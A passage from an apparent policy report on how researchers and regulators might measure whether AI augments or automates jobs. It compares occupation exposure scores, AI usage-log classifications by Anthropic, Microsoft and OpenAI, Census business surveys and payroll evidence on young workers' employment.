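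A regulator would have to decide whose rating counts. Experts know more about the software, while workers know more about the job but have a stake in the result. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may not have answered honestly because they feared for their jobs. If a tax on employers depended on the ratings, workers would have more reason to say that people are essential, and employers would have reason to encourage them.

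### Do augmentation and automation go together?

*New Frontiers* found that occupations with much augmentation also tend to have much automation. *Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reported almost the opposite. Espinal Maya had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, give each of 18,796 O\*NET tasks two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much generative AI could amplify the person doing the task and one for how fully AI could replace that person. An occupation's augmentation index was the average of its tasks' amplification scores, with more weight on important tasks. Across 430 occupations, the index had a correlation of −0.79 with an automation measure, and Espinal Maya concluded that augmentation and automation are opposing dimensions.

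The automation measure in that comparison was Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimate of the probability that computers could take over each occupation, not the index's own replacement score. That estimate predates today's language models. Autor and colleagues, by contrast, compared two scores they had built from the same patents over the same decades. Both findings can therefore be true.

The index may mainly rank occupations by how much they involve working with language and information. That would explain its correlation of +0.79 with the *β* score of Eloundou and colleagues, which closely tracks how much of a task a language model could automate, and of −0.89 with a measure of exposure to robots. It would also explain why education and professional services score highest, while transport, domestic work and construction score near the bottom. The −0.79 correlation would then reflect differences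 between occupations, such as teaching and truck driving, more than whether AI helps or replaces workers within an occupation.

### Do two raters give the same label?

A law could not rely on a label that changed with the choice of rater, and several researchers have tested whether labels do. Yin and colleagues (2026) gave Eloundou and colleagues' categories to three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that result and runs a similar check on its own exposure index with newer models.

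| Who rated | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: Gemini and a second model, GPT-5.4 mini | Whether a task is exposed | 75.1% of tasks |
| Garg and colleagues: the same two models | Substitution, augmentation or both | 48.5% of exposed tasks |
| Garg and colleagues: Gemini, with the instructions reworded | Whether a task is exposed | 84–89% of tasks |
| Yin and colleagues: three models | Exposure category | 57–73% of task labels |
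| Espinal Maya: two Claude models | Augmentation, 0 to 100 | Correlation of 0.76 |
| *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*: three models | Exposure | Correlation of 0.87–0.90 by task, 0.97 by occupation for the main model against each of the others |
| Shao and colleagues: human experts | Human Agency Scale | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) |

Regulators would most want the label for substitution or augmentation, but two models agreed on it for fewer than half of the exposed tasks. Picking at random among three labels would produce agreement about a third of the time. The models agreed much more often on whether a task was exposed at all.

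Changing the model caused more disagreement than rewording the instructions for the same model. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which applies exposure ratings to British jobs, treats the two separately because repeating a rating with one model shows only how stable that model's output is. An agency that checked its scores by rerunning the same model could find them consistent even though another model would have labeled many tasks differently.

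Averaging scores over whole occupations improves agreement between models, as the 0.97 correlation in the table shows, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out. But that result is for exposure, which does not distinguish helping workers from replacing them. A high correlation also means only that two models rank occupations similarly, and one may still give consistently higher scores. Espinal Maya's two models differed by a systematic 8.6 points, so a legal cutoff at 50, close to the average task score of 48.8, would cover a very different set of tasks depending on the model. In the test by Yin and colleagues, average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across models, so a levy proportional to it would be more than three times as high under one model as under another.

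Agreement between models does not prove accuracy either, since models can share the same errors, as Garg and colleagues note. They therefore checked their scores against what firms do. In 11 of 12 countries, their country-specific scores were better than fixed industry scores at predicting how sophisticated firms' technology was. There is less evidence for the substitution label. The label was associated with the share of Claude conversations that Anthropic, Claude's developer, classifies as automation, but the estimate became imprecise when they gave more weight to common uses.

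Labels also go out of date. Eloundou and colleagues got their ratings by prompting a model without giving it evidence or asking for its reasoning. *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that these ratings therefore give no reason to expect a label to hold as AI improves. If an agency kept the old labels, they would become wrong, but updating them could change a firm's tax bill even though the firm had done nothing differently.

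### Why one firm cannot change the score

Occupation scores are hard for a single firm to manipulate, which is a quality regulators want. *New Frontiers* matched most occupations with dozens of patents in each decade, and some with thousands, so no single patent has much influence. A firm that owned 10 of the 1,000 patents matched to an occupation, all cited equally often, could reword all 10 and move the total by at most 1%. A firm has even less influence over the model-based scores, because the Labor Department maintains O\*NET and researchers choose the model. If the support company added an approval button to its drafting tool, the score for customer-service work would stay the same.

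A whole industry could do more if its firms all reworded their patents and trade associations lobbied over how O\*NET describes their members' jobs. But this would take coordination and time, so no single firm could use it to escape next year's bill.

A firm can't easily manipulate the score because it doesn't depend on what the firm does, but for the same reason the score is useless for judging the firm. The support company in the earlier example might end up with 80 agents or 112, depending on demand. The score would be the same either way, because the occupation, tasks and software don't change. It would also be the same for a competitor that had never bought an AI tool.

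A tax based on the score could even reward employers for cutting staff. Suppose a law charged employers $500 a year for each worker in an occupation with a high automation score. The company would owe $56,000 if it grew to 112 agents, $40,000 if it cut down to 80, and nothing if it dismissed them all and let the software answer every customer. Taxing the firm's AI spending in those occupations instead would remove this reward, but two firms with the same software bill would pay the same amount even if only one had cut staff.

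Variation within an occupation makes the problem worse. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that O\*NET's standard task list cannot capture how work differs between firms. One company's customer service agents may mostly reset passwords while another's, under the same occupation code, negotiate with customers who want to cancel. An average for the occupation would overstate the effect on one group and understate it on the other.

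Scores work better for programs that are meant to treat everyone in an occupation alike. A government could use them to choose where to offer retraining first. A mistake would misdirect some money, but no employer would be wrongly accused of replacing workers. Even then, the exposure ratings would be a better choice than the substitution label, because different models' ratings match more often.

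If money depended on the score, firms could also get around it without patents or lobbying, by changing how they describe jobs. Someone has to assign each worker to an occupation, based on job titles and descriptions that employers supply. The support company could relabel its agents "account coordinators" and argue that they belong to a lower-scoring occupation.

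## Reading the logs: how Anthropic classifies conversations

An occupation's score stays the same whatever an employer does, but an AI company's logs record what its customers asked for. Several AI companies now publish statistics from their logs. The Anthropic Economic Index series is the most relevant to augmentation and replacement because it sorts conversations into "augmentation" and "automation".

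### From a conversation to a label

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, set out the original method. Claude does the reading, so Anthropic's staff normally see only totals. It works in four steps:

1. A small Claude model reads a conversation and answers whether it might involve an occupational task. If not, the conversation drops out.
2. Claude matches the conversation to one O\*NET task. The full list is too long for the model to read at once, so it chooses among 12 broad groups, then among narrower ones, and finally among individual tasks.
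3. Claude gives the conversation one of five interaction modes, or "None" if it can't tell.
4. The software discards any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, to protect privacy, and adds up the rest.

| Mode | What the person does | Example | Anthropic counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task with little further contact | Asks Claude to format a document | Automation |
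| Feedback loop | Mainly reports back what happened | Pastes in each new error message from a program | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines the result together with Claude | Asks for concrete metrics in a draft marketing strategy | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check their own work | Asks whether a database query is correct | Augmentation |

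Anthropic instructs Claude to look at how the person structures requests and to pick the mode that appears most often. The label therefore describes the exchange. It doesn't measure the effect on anyone's job or how much judgment the AI exercises. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions. Anthropic now measures autonomy separately.

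Handa and colleagues checked 150 mode labels by hand and judged 90.7% of them the best choice. They used conversations on which users had sent feedback, which may differ from ordinary conversations. They judged labels that Claude had already chosen, which is an easier test than labeling the conversations independently.

The match to O\*NET tasks is less certain. Handa and colleagues repeated the matching with a second method, grouping similar conversations first and then matching each group to a task. The two methods' results had a correlation of at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but as low as 0.47 for individual tasks, partly because many O\*NET tasks are nearly the same.

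### The shares since 2024

Anthropic reports separately on its chat product, where people type to Claude, and its business interface (the API), where customers pay by the token for requests their software sends to Claude. The figures below come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) and Anthropic's January 2026 report. The chat shares add up to slightly less than 100% because some conversations fit no mode.

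| Sample | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | Chat: directive mode alone | Business interface: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 56% | 41% | 27% | Not measured |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | About 75% |

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation in chat for the first time. Appel and colleagues offered two explanations. Better models may have let people hand over more kinds of tasks, which would put workers who do those tasks at more risk. Or people may have been learning how to delegate, in which case workers who adapt well could see higher demand and pay. The automation share would rise either way, so a government cannot use it to determine which is happening.

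By November, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Augmentation rose slightly to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

But Anthropic had also changed the model that assigns the labels, from Claude Sonnet 4 for the August data to Sonnet 4.5 for November's. Appel and colleagues had already relabeled the August conversations with the older Sonnet 3.7 and found an automation share of 45% instead of 49%. The four-point fall in that share between August and November is no larger than this difference. Directive use fell by seven points, which is harder to attribute to the classifier, and Anthropic says changing the classifier tends to have modest effects. Still, if a tax applied only when automation exceeded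 augmentation, a change of classifier could have stopped it from applying.

Researchers can also get different totals from the same release. Using the task-level data for August 2025, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* puts automation at about 40% in chat and 70% in the business interface, compared with Anthropic's 49% and 77%. The privacy filter may explain some of the gap, since it hides modes that few people used for a given task.

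Businesses seem to delegate more than people do in chat. Appel and colleagues found that automation was more common than augmentation for 97% of tasks in the business interface, compared with 47% in chat. That makes sense when a program sends Claude an invoice and files the answer without anyone reading it. But Anthropic analyzes each business request as a separate prompt and response because nothing links it to earlier requests, so back-and-forth that would be obvious in chat is harder to see.

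Suppose the support company's drafting tool uses the business interface. Each customer query produces one request and one draft, which looks directive. A support agent rewrites half the draft in the company's software, where Anthropic can't see the edits. If the agents pasted queries into a chat window and asked Claude for changes, the same work would look like task iteration. The company would need the same number of agents either way.

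*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a result from February 2026 that may have a similar cause. Automation fell sharply in the business interface, even though coding work was moving there from chat and becoming more automated in the process. Much of that work came through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. PPC Land attributes the fall to how Anthropic classifies such workflows. If that is right, the measured share of automation fell while people were delegating more.

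### Moving one mode across the line

The classification of feedback loops can determine whether augmentation or automation appears more common. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) analyzed interaction patterns for 3,364 tasks in Anthropic's data and reported 78.7% augmentation and 21.3% automation. It counted feedback loops, 32.5% of the total, as augmentation. Anthropic counts them as automation, which would raise the automation share to 53.8%.

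They describe feedback loops as people iteratively refining the AI's output, which is close to Anthropic's definition of task iteration. They also call their finding consistent with Anthropic's original analysis, although Handa and colleagues had reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation. Their share for feedback loops is much higher than Anthropic's, perhaps because they count tasks while Anthropic counts conversations. In Anthropic's data, feedback loops make up 10% to 14% of chat conversations, which is the automation share minus the directive share in the table above. If they were moved from automation to augmentation, augmentation would have led by 57% to 39% in August 2025, the month automation supposedly overtook it.

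There are reasonable arguments for either grouping. In the example Handa and colleagues give, a person runs Claude's code, copies the error message back and waits for another fix. This looks like automation because Claude does the debugging and the person relays messages, which a coding agent can do itself by running the program. But the person also decides whether the program does what it should, and may learn something.

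The line between feedback loops and task iteration has also blurred. Under the 2025 instructions, the person in a feedback loop mainly provided feedback from the environment, such as an error message. Anthropic's June 2026 report illustrates a feedback loop with someone who has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. That request is hard to distinguish from the 2025 example of task iteration, in which someone asks for concrete metrics in a draft.

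When each task gets a single label, a small difference in shares can decide it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels each O\*NET task as augmentation or automation, whichever has the larger share of Claude conversations. One task counts as augmentation because 48.23% of its conversations are augmentation and 47.87% are automation, but another 3.90% are filtered out, which could reverse the result. Another task is explaining traffic and crossing rules, which is part of the job of crossing guards, who also have to be at the crossing in person. It counts as automation because 65.52% of its conversations are directive. The rest are filtered out, so the task shows no augmentation, although nobody can see how people behaved in that third of the conversations.

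*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applied a different scale, the Human Agency Scale of Shao and colleagues, to 244,959 chatbot conversations. It put 72% at H4, where the person leads and the AI assists, and only 18.2% at H1 and H2, where the AI acts alone or nearly so. The choice of scale plausibly explains much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's, since someone who gives Claude a complete task in one message could count as leading on the agency scale and as automating on Anthropic's. It may not explain the whole gap, because the conversations also differ.

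### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

The product a person uses also affects the label. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted conversations by what they produced and compared Claude Code with its chat product and Cowork, which handles longer tasks. People made similar requests for blog posts and articles in both groups, but the median conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork and a single human prompt in Claude Code.

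Anthropic would probably label a conversation "task iteration" if someone wrote a blog post over 13 rounds, and "directive" if they got one from a single prompt. The person would put more of their own time and judgment into the first post, which could matter to a government that cares about skills. But the posts might be equally good, and a freelance writer who used to write them would lose the commission either way, so the labels are of little use for measuring the effect on the freelancer.

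Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more for the same kind of output, and the rest from differences in what they were making. More capable models do not fully explain the gap, which was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet. A company could therefore change its apparent degree of automation by giving staff a different product from the same supplier.

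### The people who delegate most

If the automation label identified harm to workers, people who use Claude in automated ways might worry about their jobs. Anthropic tested this with a survey launched in April 2026. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to up to 20 randomly sampled sessions each from mid-May to early June, then counted how many of each person's sessions were directive or feedback loops.

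People with a higher automation share were more optimistic about AI's effect on their work over the next year. This held for pay, job security, the chance of finding a new job, meaning, autonomy and human contact. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job. They were also more likely to say AI had raised the market value of their skills, even though they thought AI could do a larger share of their tasks.

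One reason not to conclude that delegation is good for workers is that enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect more, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company assumed that early adopters are keener, so it compared people who had used Claude for similar lengths of time. The results barely changed, but time on Claude seems a poor measure of eagerness to delegate. In March, Anthropic had reported that people who signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to use Claude in directive ways. The comparison could therefore fail to remove most of the difference in enthusiasm.

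The sample also leaves out many people who might have lost work to AI. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs and 23% were managers, compared with 4% and 7% of US employment. Only 12% were women, who had a lower automation share than men even in similar occupations.

Respondents could also be right about their own prospects while other people's prospects get worse. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in the next year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs. A manager who gives Claude the reports that a junior analyst used to write could reasonably expect a raise. The survey measures the manager's expectations, and the log shows a satisfied user handing over a task, but neither shows what happens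 to the analyst.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI classify usage

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft classified the person's goal and the AI's action separately. They used 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched both the goals and the actions to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks and apply across occupations. If someone asks how to fix a leaking tap, the person's goal is a repair and the AI's action is teaching. In 40% of conversations, the goal and the action had no activity in common.

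This approach avoids treating a person who gets advice as someone whose job the AI has done. It also suggests which occupations are more likely to delegate work and which to get help with it. But the labels are hard to assign consistently. Two people agreed at a kappa of about 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement), and the software agreed with people at about 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that the boundaries between activities are unclear and often there is no right answer.

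In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which people use mostly for work. They found an average of 3.26 activities per conversation on Copilot's side and 1.68 on the user's. They describe Copilot as generally "assistive toward user goals" and do not calculate an automation share. An AI that explains, advises and drafts in response to one request performs several activities without taking over the user's job, so the imbalance is not necessarily a sign of heavy automation.

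OpenAI sorts messages by intention. Its 2025 study covered 1.58 million messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nearly half of users were asking for information to help them decide something, and 40% were "doing", or having ChatGPT produce something or complete a task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. The rest were expressing themselves. "Asking" roughly matches Anthropic's learning mode, but "doing" would include both people who accept ChatGPT's first draft and people who rework it ten times. National Review quotes the study's finding that asking was growing faster than doing.

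Those messages came from ordinary chat, whereas a later OpenAI study looked at Codex, the company's agent. It measured the complexity of tasks, how many agents people ran at once and how much text the agents produced, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Intensive users ran longer tasks and several agents at a time. As the article points out, more text does not mean more finished work, and the figures don't show whether anyone's job changed.

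Another OpenAI study, *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), does indirectly cover workers other than the user. It analyzes more than 800,000 messages from US users and estimates that 16.8% of work-related messages, and 43.5% of those specific to an occupation, concern tasks that belong to an occupation other than the user's. One example is a salesperson who explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst. This expands what the salesperson can do, as OpenAI says, but it might also mean that the company needs fewer analysts.

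### What a regulator could learn from the logs

Usage logs have advantages over patents and task lists. Anthropic's reports typically draw on about a million conversations for each product, and the company now samples continuously, so it can track changes by the hour, much faster than a government survey. The labels come from what people did, so a firm could not alter them by changing what it calls a tool or its users.

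But researchers cannot tell from the log whether anyone lost work. Handa and colleagues could not see whether people copied Claude's answers, checked them against other sources or only took ideas from them. They also warn that a conversation matched to an occupation may not come from someone who works in it. In November 2025, 46% of chat conversations were for work, and the rest were personal or for coursework. A student who has Claude solve geometry problems adds to the automation share without replacing any worker. OpenAI's salesperson would probably count as augmented in any classification that considers only the person typing.

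A firm could also change its label cheaply. Suppose a government taxed business accounts whose requests were mostly directive. The support company's software could reply to each draft with a message asking for a friendlier tone. Half the requests would then look like a person refining a draft, although no person was involved. At one cent per extra message, 10,000 queries a week would cost the company $5,200 a year, far less than one agent's salary. In the business interface, the customer's program sends the "human" side of the exchange, so the provider cannot easily tell whether a person wrote it.

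*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) suggests a stricter test, based on what an interaction changes, not how many interactions there are. When someone is generating a picture of a coffee shop, for example, asking for a brighter image changes only the output, while asking for several rough versions first changes the procedure. A person can also change the target, meaning what would count as success. A classifier that counted only changes to the target would not count the support company's request for a friendlier tone. The company could also script changes to the target, but the script would have to be more elaborate and could make the replies worse.

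Fake activity can distort the data for whole regions as well as single accounts. Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of Utah's unusually heavy Claude use might come from coordinated abuse, and that the state had a much higher directive score than average. They ran checks and believe this did not drive their results. But nobody in Utah was trying to change the automation share, as some people would if money depended on it.

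The provider has a conflict of interest too. Anthropic sells Claude, chooses the model that classifies the conversations, writes that model's instructions and decides which modes count as automation. So far little depends on the results, and the company has been fairly open. It has published its data and original instructions, disclosed changes of classifier and reported that automation had overtaken augmentation. A tax on automated use would change its incentives, because customers would pay less with a provider whose classifier found less automation. Replacing one Claude model with another can change the result by four points, so a provider could end up with a lenient measure even if each of its choices was defensible.

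Checking a provider's labels is difficult because the conversations are private. Microsoft's researchers work in a system where no person can read the conversations, and Anthropic withholds small groups from its published data. These protections make sense because the logs contain medical questions, customers' details and trade secrets, but they also prevent outsiders from seeing how a particular company uses AI. A regulator that wanted to tax that company would need much more access than any researcher has now. It would also need logs from every provider the company uses, and a company that runs a downloadable model on its own servers leaves no logs with any provider.

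National statistics would require less than a tax would. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies and received aggregate results without seeing individual conversations. Under a similar arrangement, a statistics agency could choose the classifier and its instructions, keep both fixed for several years, and have each provider run them on a random sample of conversations. The agency could then publish how automated use is changing by occupation. Economists have already used Anthropic's labels alongside payroll records, and they could compare the trend with employment. Customers would have little reason to script fake conversations, because no company's tax bill would depend on the result.

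## Asking firms and counting jobs: the Census survey and payroll records

Managers know things about their company's work that an AI provider cannot see in its logs, so a government could ask them whether AI has replaced anyone. The US Census Bureau does this in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It sends the questions to a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, reaching each one roughly every 12 weeks.

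### What the Census Bureau asked first

From December 2023 to February 2024, the Bureau added a supplement about AI. As Bonney, Breaux and colleagues explain in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), businesses that had used AI in the previous six months answered three questions about their workers:

- Did AI perform tasks that employees had done before?
- If so, was the number of tasks small, moderate or large?
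- Did AI increase total employment, decrease it or leave it unchanged?

The Bureau then asked what each business expected over the next six months.

These questions cover tasks and jobs separately. The support company with the drafting tool would answer yes to the first question even if its staffing stayed the same, because software now writes the drafts. It would answer "decrease" to the last question if it cut its staff to 80 agents and "increase" if it grew to 112.

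*The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 26.6% of firms using AI said it did tasks that employees had done before, 65.2% said it did not, and 8.1% didn't know. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 84.6% had replaced only a small number. Among all the AI-using firms, 94.6% said AI had not changed their employment, 2.8% said it had raised it, and 2.6% said it had lowered it. The difference between the last two figures is too small to distinguish from sampling error. Only about 5% of firms were using AI, so roughly one firm in a thousand reported that AI had cut its staff.

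Asked about the next six months, about 34% of firms expected AI to do employees' tasks, 6.5% expected it to raise employment and 6.1% expected it to lower employment. Each share was higher than the share of firms already reporting that effect.

The survey is less informative about large companies. Bonney and colleagues also weighted the answers by each firm's number of employees. Of all workers at AI-using firms, 37.0% were at firms that didn't know whether AI had taken over tasks, and 14.9% were at firms that said it had. When the Bureau tested the questions, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and were unfamiliar with their company's technical plans.

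Bonney and colleagues also point out that they measured only direct effects at firms that use AI. The Bureau did not ask other firms how AI had affected their employment, so the results would miss jobs lost at a competitor without AI.

### The question reworded

The Bureau ran a second supplement from November 2025 to February 2026 and changed its questions. It had previously asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any business function", according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

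The U.S. Census Bureau also reworded the question about tasks. Its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), filed with the White House budget office after two rounds of trial interviews, describes this as a minor update "to emphasize different effects of AI on work related tasks". The results now distinguish firms that use AI to augment tasks, to replace them and to create new ones. The Bureau had changed the wording once before. An early draft, *Proposed Supplement Questions*, let firms say they used AI "to automate and replace operations or tasks", but the first supplement asked only whether AI did tasks that employees had done before.

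Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to augment tasks. Another 25% used it to augment tasks and also to replace or create tasks, so 91% used it for augmentation in total.

| | First supplement | Second supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that responded | About 164,500 (16%) | About 117,000 (10%) |
| Firms using AI | About 5% | About 18% |
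| Main result on tasks | 26.6% of AI users replaced some, 65.2% replaced none | 66% of AI users only augmented tasks |
| Replacers that replaced only a small number of tasks | 85% | 71% |
| Firms where AI reduced employment | 2.6% of AI users | 2% |

The share of firms that replaced nothing in the first supplement is almost the same as the share that only augmented in the second. The main results may therefore not show a real turn from replacement to augmentation, because many firms that would once have answered "no" to replacement may now be choosing an answer with a more favorable name. The two groups of AI users also differ, since the second is more than three times as large and includes firms that use AI only for office work. The fall from 85% to 71% in the table suggests that firms that do replace tasks now replace more of them, though the change in wording makes this uncertain.

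In the second supplement, firms that used AI in more business functions were more likely to report a decrease in employment, as were firms that invested more in the changes needed to run AI. Once Bonney and colleagues controlled for those two factors, the number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to decreases in employment. These are only correlations, and firms with wider AI use also reported better commercial performance.

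A firm can also honestly report augmentation when someone else has lost work. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed adults in which 20% said that AI now handles at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. A manager who replaced a freelance translator with AI might reasonably say that AI has augmented the office staff. The firm's employment would not change either, because the translator was never on the payroll.

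### Answers that cost nothing

Firms currently have little reason to slant their answers, which is a large part of why the survey is useful. The Census Bureau publishes totals and keeps individual responses confidential, and no firm pays more tax for reporting that AI has replaced employees.

It would also make the survey a poor basis for a tax. If the support company were taxed for replacing tasks, it could report augmentation and point to the agents who still send every reply, without altering the software, renaming a job or adding an approval button. It could also give the form to someone in accounting, who could truthfully answer "don't know".

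Penalties for false answers would help only if an auditor could tell which answers were false, and both "augment" and "replace" can accurately describe the drafting tool. The government would also lose its best statistics on the subject, because firms would start giving the answers their tax advisers recommended.

### Counting workers instead

It is harder to shade a payroll record, because a firm has to pay the people in it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. They first released the study in August 2025, and the figures here come from the August 2026 revision. The method has four steps:

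1. They took monthly records from firms that appeared in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.
2. They used job titles to assign each worker to an occupation.
3. They ranked occupations by the *β* exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.
4. They compared how employment in the groups had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, separately for each age group.

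Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

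Base pay changed much less than employment. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship to AI exposure. But the payroll records leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed occupations.

These results are compatible with the Census survey, in which almost every firm reported no change in employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. At a firm with 100 employees, ten of them in that age group, a 19% shortfall in the group is about two people. If the firm hired two older workers instead, its managers would truthfully report no change.

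### Do Anthropic's labels predict who loses?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then asked whether it mattered how people used AI. Anthropic publishes the share of Claude conversations about each occupation's tasks that count as automation or augmentation, based on how the person interacts with Claude. The researchers call augmentation "complementary" use because "augmenting" has a different technical meaning in growth economics.

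Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment declined in the occupations with the highest automation shares. Occupations with high augmentation shares did not show this pattern. The two shares and overall use of Claude tend to rise together, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated their effects jointly. They measured each in standard deviations, or typical distances from the average.

| Age group | Change in employment per standard deviation of automation | Change per standard deviation of augmentation |
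|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 points | +1.6 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 points | +1.0 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (not distinguishable from zero) | +2.4 points |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar automation result for the youngest workers, −8.4 points, when they used Anthropic's later releases. Those releases come from different classifiers and include business use as well as chat, so the result does not depend on one model's labels. The evidence for augmentation is weaker. The estimated effect of augmentation on the youngest workers turned slightly negative in the later data, but was still too small to distinguish from zero.

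This is the best evidence so far that a label based on how people use AI can predict what happens to jobs. Part of the explanation may be the kind of knowledge young workers have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, gained through practice. They had a language model score 7,514 job titles on how much they rely on each. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The first pattern was no longer significant after they controlled for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree.

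Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) uses the same labels to calculate how exposed an occupation is, giving automated use full weight and, by assumption, augmentative use half weight. A tax that copied this formula would also charge for augmentation, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear harm from it.

### Other explanations for the gap

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates reduce hiring. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet raised this as an alternative explanation. Other critics have pointed to remote work and to the pandemic's effect on education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups of occupations for workers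 aged 22 to 25, at firms in the data since 2018.

| What they accounted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

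Adjusting for education halves the gap. It is unclear whether this counts against AI as the cause, because exposed occupations are mostly graduate jobs. The adjustment removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces what people learn in college, but it removes a distortion if graduates' job prospects worsened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range.

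The evidence conflicts on whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link faded once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work weakened. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler classified hires by the seniority of the role, while the payroll analysis used workers' age.

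### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Some of the trouble in exposed jobs predates generative AI, as Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues argued in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see earlier trends in their data. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. They attribute 13 points of the fall to the end of the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 came later and took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. If the end of the boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped in late 2022.

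Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, looked further back and distinguished execution (producing a first version of something) from evaluation (judging whether it is right). White-collar occupations heavy in execution have had slower employment growth in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022. Generative AI can't have caused the slower growth in the earlier periods. The relationship between employment and the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues was steeper in 2022–2025 than during the pandemic, but Gan does not treat this as proof of an AI effect.

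When asked about the critics' doubts, Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The persistence makes a temporary cause such as interest rates less likely, but it does not rule out a slow shift, begun before ChatGPT, away from hiring graduates into office jobs.

### Whose jobs, and whose conversations

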